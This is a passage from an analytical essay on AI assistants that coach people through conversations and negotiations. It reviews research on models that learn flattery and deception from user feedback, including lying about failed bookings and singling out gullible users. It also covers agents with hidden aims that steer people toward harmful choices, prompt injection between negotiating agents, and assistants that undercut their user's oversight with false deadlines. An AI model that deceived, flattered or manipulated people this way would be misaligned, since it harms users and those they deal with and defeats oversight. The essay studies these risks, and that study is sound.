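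*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before its release, but that favourable results from trials with users persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The model may well have encouraged a user who asked whether to send an angry message to their brother.

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation how much worse this could get. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained the model toward highly rated responses and away from poorly rated ones. They repeated this until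 the ratings stopped rising.

| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot therapist | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers |
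| Asking about politics | Agreement | To endorse extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds. The researchers then made the therapy users more realistic, so that most of them rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions, which hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It gave them harmful encouragement and behaved properly with everyone else. A model that can tell users apart gets the most approval this way, because both groups reward it. An assistant that reads its user's mail would have much more information about them than a short description provides.

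Fixing the problem was difficult. Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking case this stopped the lies, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Penalising pressure can therefore lead a model to find another way to influence users. Ordinary safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

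The researchers also let some models write out private reasoning before they answered. In it, the models nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to deceive them. This reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but it shows that a model's stated concern for the user is weak evidence that its influence is benign.

This was a small model from 2024, but larger models of the period, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. More importantly, the researchers wrote the simulated users to reward harm and describe one of their four situations as unrealistic. Their results show what approval training can produce if some users reward bad advice, but they don't measure how many real users do.

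### Findings since 2024

Williams's models could distinguish easily swayed users from others, whereas a company training on millions of ratings often can't tell what each person wants. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers had asked whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged half of the writers to be in the wrong.

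Before training, the model cleared about 34% of the writers who were at fault. Training without any validation-seekers barely changed this share, but each additional ten percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by three or four points. The model became more likely to side with writers whether or not they were at fault, though it could still tell the two groups apart about as well as before.

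Asking for honesty hardly reduced the effect of training. Training made the model clear writers who were at fault more often, by 11 points when they asked it to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 points when they didn't ask. Users who want the truth can therefore get flattery because other users rewarded it.

When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model behaved more like Williams's model. It told users who wanted validation that they weren't at fault at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were, and became stricter with other users who were at fault. So training can lead a model to harm a few users a lot if it has information about what they want, while without that information the harm can be smaller but spread across many users. An assistant that knows its user's goals and history is closer to the first case.

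Both studies depend on simulated people, and there is less evidence that real people reward flattery in general. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large datasets in which people had compared AI responses. The preferred response was more often the more agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. People often preferred agreement because it was right, such as when the user had stated a true fact.

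The datasets differ most on mistaken moral claims, including claims about how to treat other people. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on responses, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which collects judgments from five countries to study differences in values, it was −2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people judge differently depending on the role the task gives them. The difference between the datasets weakens the claim that training on human feedback always produces flattery, but it isn't very reassuring about assistants, because someone rating advice about their own quarrel is probably more like a Chatbot Arena voter choosing the response they personally like.

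The same study found a larger effect from personalisation. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile immediately before a question raised inappropriate agreement, where the model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, by about seven points. Kelley and Riedl found no detectable effect from random profiles, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each question for the person in the profile, much as an assistant's records are about the person asking.

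People seem to trust an assistant more when it agrees with them. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with an assistant that took one side. Those who agreed with it rated it as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. An assistant trained on such ratings would learn to agree, and its users might then be more willing to follow its next suggestion.

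### When somebody else has a stake

A provider can also add its own interests, or a sponsor's, to the score alongside the user's goal or approval.

Suppose a man asks his assistant where to suggest for a second date. His date has a 62% chance of saying yes to a small Italian restaurant and a 60% chance of saying yes to a chain that pays the assistant's provider. If the assistant scores each restaurant by that chance but adds 0.03 for the payment, the chain wins by 0.63 to 0.62. The man's chance of a yes falls by two percentage points, which he will never notice, and he sends the invitation as his own idea. A small weight on a sponsor's payment is enough to decide close cases, where the user is also least likely to detect it.

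Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) argue in *AI loyalty* that assistants should put their users first, as people expect of doctors and lawyers, who have a legal duty of loyalty to their clients. They define an AI system as loyal to the extent that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes any that remain transparent, and prioritises the user's interests. They also expect loyal assistants to be more helpful, because people will share more with an assistant they trust.

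Aguirre and colleagues argue that it is not enough for providers to disclose their conflicts of interest and let users decide, because a provider will either bury the disclosure in terms of use that nobody reads or show it so often that people ignore it, as they do with privacy notices. They would rather remove clear conflicts. Where some remain, they want the assistant to make them obvious and to let users or auditors inspect what it is trying to achieve.

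Disclosing sponsorship would be especially awkward for an assistant that speaks through an earbud during a conversation, because a one-word suggestion such as "Luigi's" leaves no room for the word "sponsored". Lachman (2026) points out in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* that people know a billboard or a used-car salesman is trying to sell them something, but that a pitch can be harder to recognise when it comes in the voice of a trusted friend.

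The AI scholar Kate Crawford gave a broader version of this warning in *Wired* in December 2024, calling personal agents "manipulation engines". She argued that the agents' friendliness and convenience would lead people to give them access to their lives, and would hide whose interests the agents served. Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, has focused on how such influence would work. In a 2023 paper on what he calls the manipulation problem, he describes a conversational agent that tries an approach, observes how the person reacts and adjusts. An advertisement can't adjust while someone is reading it. Ruth's assistant uses its user model in a similar way, but to get her a raise.

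Crawford and Rosenberg are making predictions, and what they fear could also happen without a sponsor. A perfectly loyal assistant could run Rosenberg's loop for its user's benefit. Aguirre and colleagues would ideally have the assistant learn a user's values from the user's choices, but it could misread those choices. If Ruth always goes quiet when Colin does, the assistant might conclude that she values peace over money, and if "Last chance" always works on her, it might conclude that she likes being pushed.

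Some evidence suggests that AI-written text can move people toward a purchase. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that readers of a chatbot's summary of a product review were 32% more likely to buy the product than readers of the original. The summaries presented the products more positively, though no seller had paid for this. To learn how far an assistant can push people toward an option that is bad for them, researchers have to give it that aim.

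### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss decisions with an AI agent. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included a probable scam, something over budget and a cheap device with an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the agent for at least ten turns.

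All the agents ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's personality scores. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had secret instructions to steer people toward one of the harmful options. It earned 100 points for success, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same secret aim and a list of psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

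| | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved toward the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved toward the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The first and third rows include people who switched from one harmful option to another. Giving the agent a list of tactics barely raised these rates, so a hidden aim was enough to produce them. The agent with the list also seldom used the tactics that most resemble "Last chance". In conversations about purchases, 3% of its responses used urgency and 2.4% used guilt, while about 30% associated the harmful option with pleasant feelings.

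Most people still found the manipulative agents helpful. In the purchasing scenarios, 86.8% said so about the agent with only a hidden aim, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent. But 13.2% of those who used the hidden-aim agent mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them, as did 28.9% of those who used the agent with the list of tactics. More may have noticed, since nobody asked them about this directly.

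The purchasing scenarios are a fair model of covert sponsorship, in which an assistant recommends a product for reasons it doesn't reveal, but they probably exaggerate how easily it works. The products had no brand names, and the participants spent none of their own money and shopped for an imaginary customer's needs. Each group had only about 40 people, who each made three decisions. The main effect is large enough to remain in a statistical model that accounts for those repeated decisions, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

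The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are much larger, with 10,101 participants recruited in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe investment fund and a risky one, or chose between two fictional health supplements. They rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject.

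About a third of them read information cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the subject for at least five turns with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret aim of bringing them to one side. For half of these participants, the researchers used explicit steering, instructing the model to use manipulative tactics. For the other half, they used non-explicit steering, giving the model the same secret aim without instructing it to manipulate, and telling it not to deceive people or make things up.

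The following table shows how many people switched to the side that the model or the cards favoured, among those who began on the opposite side. The percentages come from the participant counts and odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues report.

| | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
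| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model was very effective on investments but much less effective on supplements, where non-explicit steering did no better than the cards. Participants found the model repetitive and unhelpful on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The health cards were also unusually persuasive.

Some people also acted on their new opinions. In the investment task, 62% of those who experienced explicit steering staked part of a real bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards. On public policy, talking to the model made people more willing to sign a petition but had no clear effect on donations. Results also varied by country, with India differing from the other two on most measures, so a test in one place or on one subject doesn't reliably predict results in others.

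We can't attribute these shifts to manipulation alone. Even a model that argues fairly can answer people's questions and hold their attention in ways that a card can't. Unlike the study by Sabour and colleagues, these experiments had no neutral chatbot to separate these effects from manipulation. The experiments do show that a model with a secret aim can change people's minds even when instructed not to deceive them.

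### Did the pressure do the work?

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used eight manipulative cues, including fear, guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. They had another language model do the counting, and only for public policy, the subject on which they had checked its judgments. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The second figure matters more for ordinary products because it shows that a model can manipulate when given only a goal.

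Manipulating people more often didn't reliably persuade more of them. The model used manipulative cues in more than three times as many responses with explicit steering as with the other kind, but the two had statistically indistinguishable effects when the topic was public policy. For investments and supplements, explicit steering worked better on some measures but not on others.

The type of cue seemed to matter. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged a group of people or raised doubts about sources such as the news media. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it was.

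These results give reason to doubt the worked example's assumption that pressure raises adoption from 50% to 90%. If fear often backfires, an optimiser that tracks results will use it less. Sabour's agent, which mostly relied on pleasant associations, may better indicate what such an optimiser would choose. But these results are averages over many people who each interacted with the model once. After a year of meetings, Ruth's assistant might be able to predict that fear works on her, even if it doesn't work on most people.

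### When the user shares the goal

In both sets of experiments, the model had a covert goal that the participant hadn't chosen. Ruth's assistant has the goal she gave it, and only its reasons for choosing particular words are hidden. Neither study tested that situation, so their success rates don't measure how easily an assistant can manipulate people toward what they have said they want.

Ruth might be easier to manipulate, because some of Sabour's participants noticed that the agent seemed to have an ulterior motive, and Ruth's assistant has none. She also wants to be convinced, since she asked for help with her tendency to give in. On the other hand, people know a good deal about their own goals, so Ruth may be harder to mislead about whether to confront Colin than a stranger is about which imaginary fitness tracker to buy.

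*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes research with 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who had asked an AI model for help with their analysis. When the consultants challenged the model's analysis, it argued harder instead of reconsidering, even when it was wrong, and added appeals to its credibility, to logic and to emotion. A model can therefore pressure users while doing a task they want done. However, this model was defending its own answer, which is different from pushing the consultants to act on a goal of theirs.

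In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) study explanations that match the criteria a person already uses to decide. They point out that such explanations can steer people, especially when they are inaccurate but plausible. If an assistant had learned that Ruth responds to fairness, it could steer her in the same way by presenting every suggestion in terms of fairness.

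Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people who are about to ask for a raise and having them state a target. Half would get an assistant that uses only plain wording, and half one that uses whatever wording it predicts will work best on them. Researchers could record how many people adopted the suggestions and how much money they got. A week later, they could explain to participants how the assistant had chosen its words and ask whether they would let it do so again, with the most useful answers coming from people who got their raise but said no.

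## What is owed to the people who receive the replies

The managers in such an experiment would have a stake in it too. Ruth at least chose to use her assistant, while Colin doesn't know it is involved. The choice rule scores his reactions only by their effect on Ruth's pay, and leaves out any other effect a reply has on him.

Protecting Ruth from pressure doesn't protect Colin, because an assistant could be plain and honest in every cue it gives her and still tell her which of his weaknesses to exploit.

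### A true sentence about Dana

Suppose Ruth's mail includes a message from last spring in which Colin blamed himself for losing Dana, a scheduler who left after he refused her a raise. The assistant predicts that he will give in if someone reminds him of her. It waits until he has apologised for the tight budget, then says "Mention Dana". Ruth assumes this is about her workload and says, truthfully, "I've been covering Dana's routes since she left." Colin reddens and offers $56,000.

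Colin believes he has heard what was on Ruth's mind, but the assistant chose the subject and the moment for their effect on him. On Klenk's account this is careless influence, because the assistant would have used Dana's name whether or not it gave Colin a reason to pay more. The influence is also hidden from him, although Susser and colleagues would ask who intended to hide it. On Noggle's account, whether this is manipulation depends on whether Colin's guilt fits the facts. If he treated Dana unfairly and is about to do the same to Ruth, the reminder may help him see it. If Dana was leaving anyway, the assistant is exploiting his mistaken guilt.

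Ruth herself has hardly manipulated anyone, since she doesn't know what her sentence is meant to do. But if Colin later feels that she used Dana against him, he will blame her, and she won't know why.

### Coaches and speechwriters

A friend who knew Colin could have given Ruth the same advice, and it would have been just as unkind to him. Coaches and speechwriters also study an audience and choose words that will move it. The tactic isn't worse when software suggests it, but software makes it easier to use and harder to notice in several ways.

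A friend would probably have explained the advice by saying, "Mention Dana, he feels terrible about her." Ruth could then have refused or knowingly chosen the tactic. A two-word cue leads her to say the same sentence without making that choice.

Colin also knows that people prepare for meetings, just as audiences know that ministers have speechwriters. He can discount a polished opening, but he is likely to assume that Ruth's answer to something he said two seconds ago is her own. In a 2026 article from the Kellogg School of Management, Leigh Thompson, who teaches negotiation at Northwestern University, describes negotiators arriving with AI as "a silent partner".

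A friend would know some office gossip, but the assistant can search years of mail that people wrote for other purposes. A friend's bad advice also affects only one office, while if an assistant with a million users finds that guilt works on managers, its replies will make a great many managers feel guilty.

Widespread use of these assistants could also make many negotiations fairer by making skilled help cheap. Skilled coaches are expensive, and Ruth's employer can afford one more easily than she can. *PieArena* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-5 matched or outperformed business students who had taken a semester of negotiation training.

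A reasonable test is whether Ruth could tell Colin why she said what she said. She could easily explain why she brought up the Leeds contract, but explaining the remark about Dana would embarrass her and probably undo its effect. She can apply this test only if she knows what a line is for, so an assistant that respected Colin would tell her before she sends it or leave the line out.

The developers' rules would only partly settle the case. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude forbids Claude to deceive the people it deals with, including those it isn't working for. When a user wants help influencing somebody else, Claude's decision rests mainly on a judgment about harm. Claude would therefore break a stricter rule by emailing Colin a lie than by suggesting that Ruth send one. OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec rules out using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.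 "Mention Dana" is targeted, but to apply the rule, a model would first have to recognise a true sentence about workload as manipulation.

### Experiments on coached negotiation

There is little public evidence about how live coaching affects the person on the other side. An experiment that Harang Ju of MIT described at a summit in March 2025 should help. The abstract is in *PON AI Summit*, from the Program on Negotiation, a research group based at Harvard. The experiment is preregistered (the researchers recorded their plans in advance), and participants negotiate in pairs by chat. Some have no AI, while others receive suggested messages from a model prompted for fluent wording alone, or for fluent wording plus warmth or dominance. Ju hypothesizes that the suggestions will improve both the deals and how fair they seem, provided the style suits the person.

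The abstract contains no results, and the team doesn't appear to have published any since. Jared Curhan, who co-chaired the summit, listed the benefits of real-time feedback among the summit's lessons, but the summary by MIT Sloan Executive Education contains no figures for them.

Coaching between negotiations has more support. A system called ACE identifies a user's mistakes after a practice negotiation. In an experiment with two consecutive rounds, its feedback improved performance significantly more than no feedback or another kind of feedback did. Users coached this way have time to understand a tactic before they use it on anyone.

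Preliminary results from Michelle Vaccaro of MIT, also among the Program on Negotiation abstracts, come closer to Colin's position, because her participants negotiated directly with chatbots. Chatbots told to be warm left people more satisfied but got worse deals for themselves, and those told to be dominant did the reverse. Chatbots told to be both did better on both measures than chatbots with no such instructions. In a negotiation over price alone, whatever the chatbot gains the person loses, so some people may have paid more and been more satisfied. A recipient's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of fair treatment.

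### What recipients believe when nobody tells them

AI help can change what a recipient believes about the sender even without a manipulative tactic. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues. An AI model then wrote its own version of each opinion, which the writers could edit until it reflected their views. They edited it only 23% of the time. About 10,000 other people rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved.

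Readers rated the AI-assisted writers 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. Readers also thought they were richer and better educated, and the odds of taking them for native English speakers were about four times as high. The writers liked seeming clearer, but most didn't want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about these effects made no reliable difference to how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

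These impressions affected what readers did. In a trust game, 802 people each had 20 pence and decided how much to give to a paragraph's writer, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. People gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more on average. In another test with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did.

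Both effects were largest where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and Röttger and colleagues conclude that this distortion caused them. That may be partly right, but the AI also changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so some readers may simply have trusted a good paragraph more than a bad one.

A developer can reduce the distortion. Röttger and colleagues had a model produce several drafts and select the one predicted to seem closest in extremity to the writer's own text. This cut the added extremity by about 55%, but writers then preferred the AI's version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Developers who want satisfied users therefore have a reason not to use this method, and the readers who would benefit from it aren't their customers.

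### What recipients think when they know

In Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues' *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), 280 people imagined receiving a message from a friend called John after a neighbourhood event. Some saw a label stating that AI had helped write parts of it. Participants then rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label |
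|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem less warm when he was being kind, but had no significant effect when he was being unpleasant. Khadpe and colleagues think people treat a labelled message as weaker evidence about its sender, whether the message is kind or unpleasant. They had tested this idea on another 119 people, who rated how likely a warm person would be to write as John had, and how likely a cold person would be. Dividing the first rating by the sum of the two gives a score, where 0.5 means the message is no evidence of whether John is warm or cold. The label lowered the score for apologies from 0.75 to 0.50 and raised the score for blame from 0.39 to 0.50, although the change for blame could be due to chance.

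Few people thought worse of John's motives. When asked why he had used AI, they most often guessed that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 of the 145 reasons the researchers coded concerned bad character. But the friend and his messages were imaginary, and an apology after a real quarrel might matter more.

People who ask AI how to handle their relationships may be more forgiving when others do the same. In interviews with such people reported in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a few found it insincere, but most saw it as a sign of effort. One woman said she almost cried when she learned that her mother had asked an AI how to get closer to her.

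Being labelled as AI can cost a person money in bargaining. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points over ten rounds, with a real bonus based on one round. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. All the players were human, but some were labelled as AI on the others' screens. In mixed groups, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round, £0.73 against £0.88. Other players left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms when they were included.

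Some groups read that the AI was acting on behalf of a human. This barely narrowed the gap, which was £0.15 a round, compared with £0.16 when the AI was described as independent. Players may have expected an AI to accept less, or may have cared less about being fair to it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it didn't test a human who openly uses an assistant. It does suggest that people who send an AI to bargain for them could lose money by being open about it.

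### Whether to tell them

The best argument for disclosure is that recipients use a person's words as evidence about that person. Colin may take Ruth's firmness as a sign that she is ready to leave and set his offer accordingly. The people who received the romantic messages Claude scripted had more at stake, since they were deciding whether to get close to the sender. Khadpe's participants drew weaker conclusions when they knew about the AI, so hiding it withholds information that people would use.

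Secrecy can also hurt people who write their own messages. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes the "Replicant Effect", in which readers who believe they are seeing a mix of AI and human writing distrust whatever they take to be AI-written. They can guess wrong, and then someone who spent an evening writing an apology gets no credit for it.

One argument against disclosure is that it penalises people who are honest. The same paper summarises 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust whether or not people already suspected it. But undisclosed help raised trust in Röttger's trust game, so a disclosure rule that nobody can enforce would mostly reward people for breaking it. Recipients would also learn little from a general label, because "written with the help of AI" covers both a corrected spelling and the remark about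 Dana.

A general label would be hardest on people who need assistance to speak. Weinberg rarely accepted his assistant's suggestions, but a label on every conversation would encourage people to doubt that his words were his own. If people treated him as Godazgar's players treated those labelled AI, he could also get worse offers because of a speech impairment. People working in a second language could face a milder version of this problem.

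A better rule would depend on what the assistant is doing to the recipient. Weinberg's assistant tried only to finish his sentences as he would, whereas Ruth's chooses words to change how Colin reacts. That gives Colin a reason to know about the assistant that Weinberg's friends don't have, and Ruth could tell him in one sentence before they start. She might lose some of her advantage, or Colin might refuse to talk until she takes the earbud out, which he is entitled to do.

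People who use an assistant only to find words for what they mean owe their recipients much less. They shouldn't lie about the help if somebody asks, and they may want to mention it when the wording itself is supposed to show care, as in a letter of condolence. Otherwise, how they find their words seems to be their own business.

### When both sides have assistants

Suppose Colin also has an earbud, and his assistant suggested going quiet. It has noticed that Ruth softens when he stops talking, so it tells him "Wait". Hers responds with "Last chance". She might end up with the same $55,000 that they would have agreed on by themselves, after both assistants had exploited her nervousness to counter each other.

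*AI meets Negotiation Expertise* describes an experiment with 120 experienced negotiators in which the advantage does seem to cancel out when both sides can use a language model. When only one side could use one, buyers with a model gained 48.2% more value than their counterparts, and sellers with a model gained 40.6% more. When both sides had one, their gains differed by only 2.2%, and their combined gains were 84.4% higher than in negotiations without AI. These figures are rough because at most 60 pairs were divided among several conditions. The participants also used the models mostly to prepare, which gives people more chance to find a good deal than getting suggested replies during the conversation does.

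A larger experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), found smaller benefits. In it, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with each player valuing the colours differently. In each game all three had access to the same kind of help: an advisor that proposed trades, a coach that commented on the player's own proposals, or a delegate that traded for them. Only the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains (p = 0.033), and that result was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.10). Players often changed or ignored the advisor's proposals, yet 44% liked the advisor best and only 19% preferred the delegate.

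Players who weren't using the delegates also gained 21.6% more, because the delegates proposed better trades. This is good for recipients, but the players had little opportunity to talk, so a delegate couldn't have made anyone feel guilty. Assistants that find better trades can benefit both sides. If both assistants are only trying to get a bigger share of the same salary budget, their efforts largely offset each other, and both people still have to put up with the tactics.

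When assistants negotiate directly, they can also attack each other. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyses an MIT competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Warm agents did better on every main measure, while dominant agents were good at claiming value for themselves. Some agents used prompt injection, hiding instructions in a message to take control of the AI that reads it. One of the top agents tried to extract its counterpart's private information, according to MIT Sloan. If Ruth's assistant negotiated with Colin's by email, such an attack might make it reveal the lowest salary she would accept.

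Giving Ruth and Colin equal assistance wouldn't restore what they used to learn from each other. Colin's silence used to mean that he was uncomfortable, and a firm request from Ruth meant that she had made up her mind. When both have assistants, either might mean only that an assistant prompted it. The assistance probably won't be equal either, because the freight company can pay for a better assistant than Ruth can and has access to everybody's mail.

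## Whether a user can check suggestions as they arrive

Ruth is the only person in Colin's office who hears her assistant's suggestions, so only she can stop a bad one. Real-time control is a user's ability to understand, change or stop the assistant's influence before it takes effect. Ruth's control seems limited, because she has only about a second to decide whether to follow a cue, and by then the cue "Last chance" has already frightened her. She can still ignore any cue, and the assistant can't make her say anything.

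### What an overseer needs

A similar problem arises when a person has to catch mistakes by an AI system that assesses job applicants or helps diagnose diseases. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions that such a person must meet to be effective.

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
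- Epistemic access is "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". Overseers have to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what would prevent it.
- Self-control is the ability to choose any available action and follow through. People lose it when they are badly short of sleep, or so bored that their minds wander. Somebody who hits the stop button by reflex to save a colleague from a factory robot still has it.
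- Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software could use the position to make its decisions worse.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the situation. On this account, people with causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also morally responsible for what happens.

Sterz and colleagues were writing about high-risk systems, but their conditions fit an assistant's user quite well.

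| Condition | User checks a draft | User hears a live prompt | Assistant sends without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can edit or delete every word | Can ignore the cue but can't unhear it | Can only set goals and permissions beforehand |
| Epistemic access | Sees the whole message and can look things up | Hears a few words and no reasons | Learns what the assistant sent afterward, if at all |
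| Self-control | Usually good, unless tired or rushed | Weakened by nerves and the waiting listener | Has no decision to make at the time |
| Fitting intentions | May want the task off the desk | May want the silence to end | May have granted permission to avoid thinking about it |

Ruth can't judge the live prompt "Last chance" until she hears it, and hearing it is what frightens her. She can control her reply but has very little control over how the prompt affects her. The overseer of a factory robot, by contrast, can stop its arm before it hits anyone. Two of the writers in the *Reactive Writers* study had the same difficulty as Ruth with suggestions they disliked.

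The assistant can also weaken the abilities Ruth needs to oversee it. A false deadline makes it harder for her to tell what is true, and panic reduces her self-control. An assistant that maximises raises has no reason to preserve these abilities.

Ruth's intentions are also divided. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who uses hiring software to find the best candidates and also has to check it for unfairness. These duties can conflict, because correcting unfairness may mean inviting people whom the software ranks lower. Ruth wants the raise and is also the only person checking how the assistant gets it, so a cue that seems likely to work will look more acceptable to her than it should.

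When an assistant sends replies by itself, users must do their checking in advance, which isn't always worse. Ruth could probably think more carefully about what her assistant should be allowed to say to Colin on a quiet evening than in his office. But she would be making the rules before the conversation, without knowing that Colin's job is at risk or that he is about to mention Dana.

### Four words a second

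*ChatMuse*, the mixed-reality assistant for group conversations, assumes a reading speed of 238 words a minute, a figure from research on adults silently reading non-fiction. At that speed, about four words a second, a 15-word suggestion on smart glasses takes about 3.75 seconds to read.

Conversation moves much faster. In the dialogues that Chen and colleagues generated to train their earpiece, turns are half a second apart on average. A language model wrote those dialogues, so the figure is only a rough guide to how people talk. Still, someone who took nearly four seconds to answer every remark would seem distracted or upset.

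| Suggestion | Time to take it in | Time before a reply is due |
|---|---|---|
| Two whispered words | About 0.7 seconds | About half a second |
| 15 words on smart glasses | 3.75 seconds | About half a second |
| 50 words, the most *ChatMuse* displays | 12.5 seconds | About half a second |
| A 150-word draft email | 37.5 seconds | Often hours |

These times cover only reading or hearing the words. To check "Last chance", Ruth would also have to consider whether there is a deadline, how the assistant could know about it and what else she might say. If the same claim appeared in a draft email, she could search her mail for the deadline, ask a colleague or leave the draft until morning.

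Chen and colleagues measured how long participants took to start answering in their quiz interviews, including any "um" at the beginning. The average was 3.29 seconds without help, 4.89 seconds with whispered cues, and 13.38 seconds when participants looked up the answer by typing to a chatbot. Five participants also tried asking the chatbot aloud, which took them 11.67 seconds on average. The whispered cues therefore added only 1.6 seconds. Hearing two words takes almost half of that, so participants can't have spent long deciding whether to trust the cue, unless they did so while still trying to remember the answer themselves.

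The timing of the cues makes them harder to check. Chen and colleagues trained the small model to decide whether to help only during silences, so help tends to arrive when the wearer may already need to speak. Sterz and colleagues point out that extreme time pressure can deprive an overseer of causal power as well as knowledge, because the chance to override a system may pass before the overseer can act. Ruth might be halfway through saying a cue when she realises it is wrong.

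She can give herself more time by saying "Let me think about that for a moment." This gives her real control without any technology, but Colin may take the pause as weakness, and it prolongs the kind of silence that makes her give in.

### The empty veto

More time doesn't help much if the user can only say yes or no to a single suggestion. Suppose that, after a week's reflection, Ruth would rate three possible emails to Colin as follows on a scale from 0 to 10: 8 for one that argues from the Leeds contract, 4 for one that plays on his guilt about Dana, and 3 for one that drops the subject.

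Her assistant shows her only the email about Dana. She judges it without error, sees that it is better than dropping the subject, and approves it. Her veto guaranteed her something better than a 3, but it couldn't get her the 8 because she didn't know that email was possible. The assistant chooses which email she sends from among all those she would accept.

Now suppose the assistant has also told her, wrongly, that pay decisions close tonight, and she therefore believes that sending nothing is worth only 1. She will then approve an email worth 2, even though sending nothing is actually better. A veto protects people only from replies that seem worse than the alternative, and here the assistant has given her a false belief about the alternative.

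A user can approve every word and still have little control, because the user sees only one option, doesn't know what the assistant left out, and may be judging the option by what the assistant has said. This matters least when the user can easily write something else. Ruth could delete the email and start again, or ask for a version that doesn't mention Dana. When the assistant gives her a cue in her ear, she can do neither, and her only practical alternative to following it is to say what she would have said without help.

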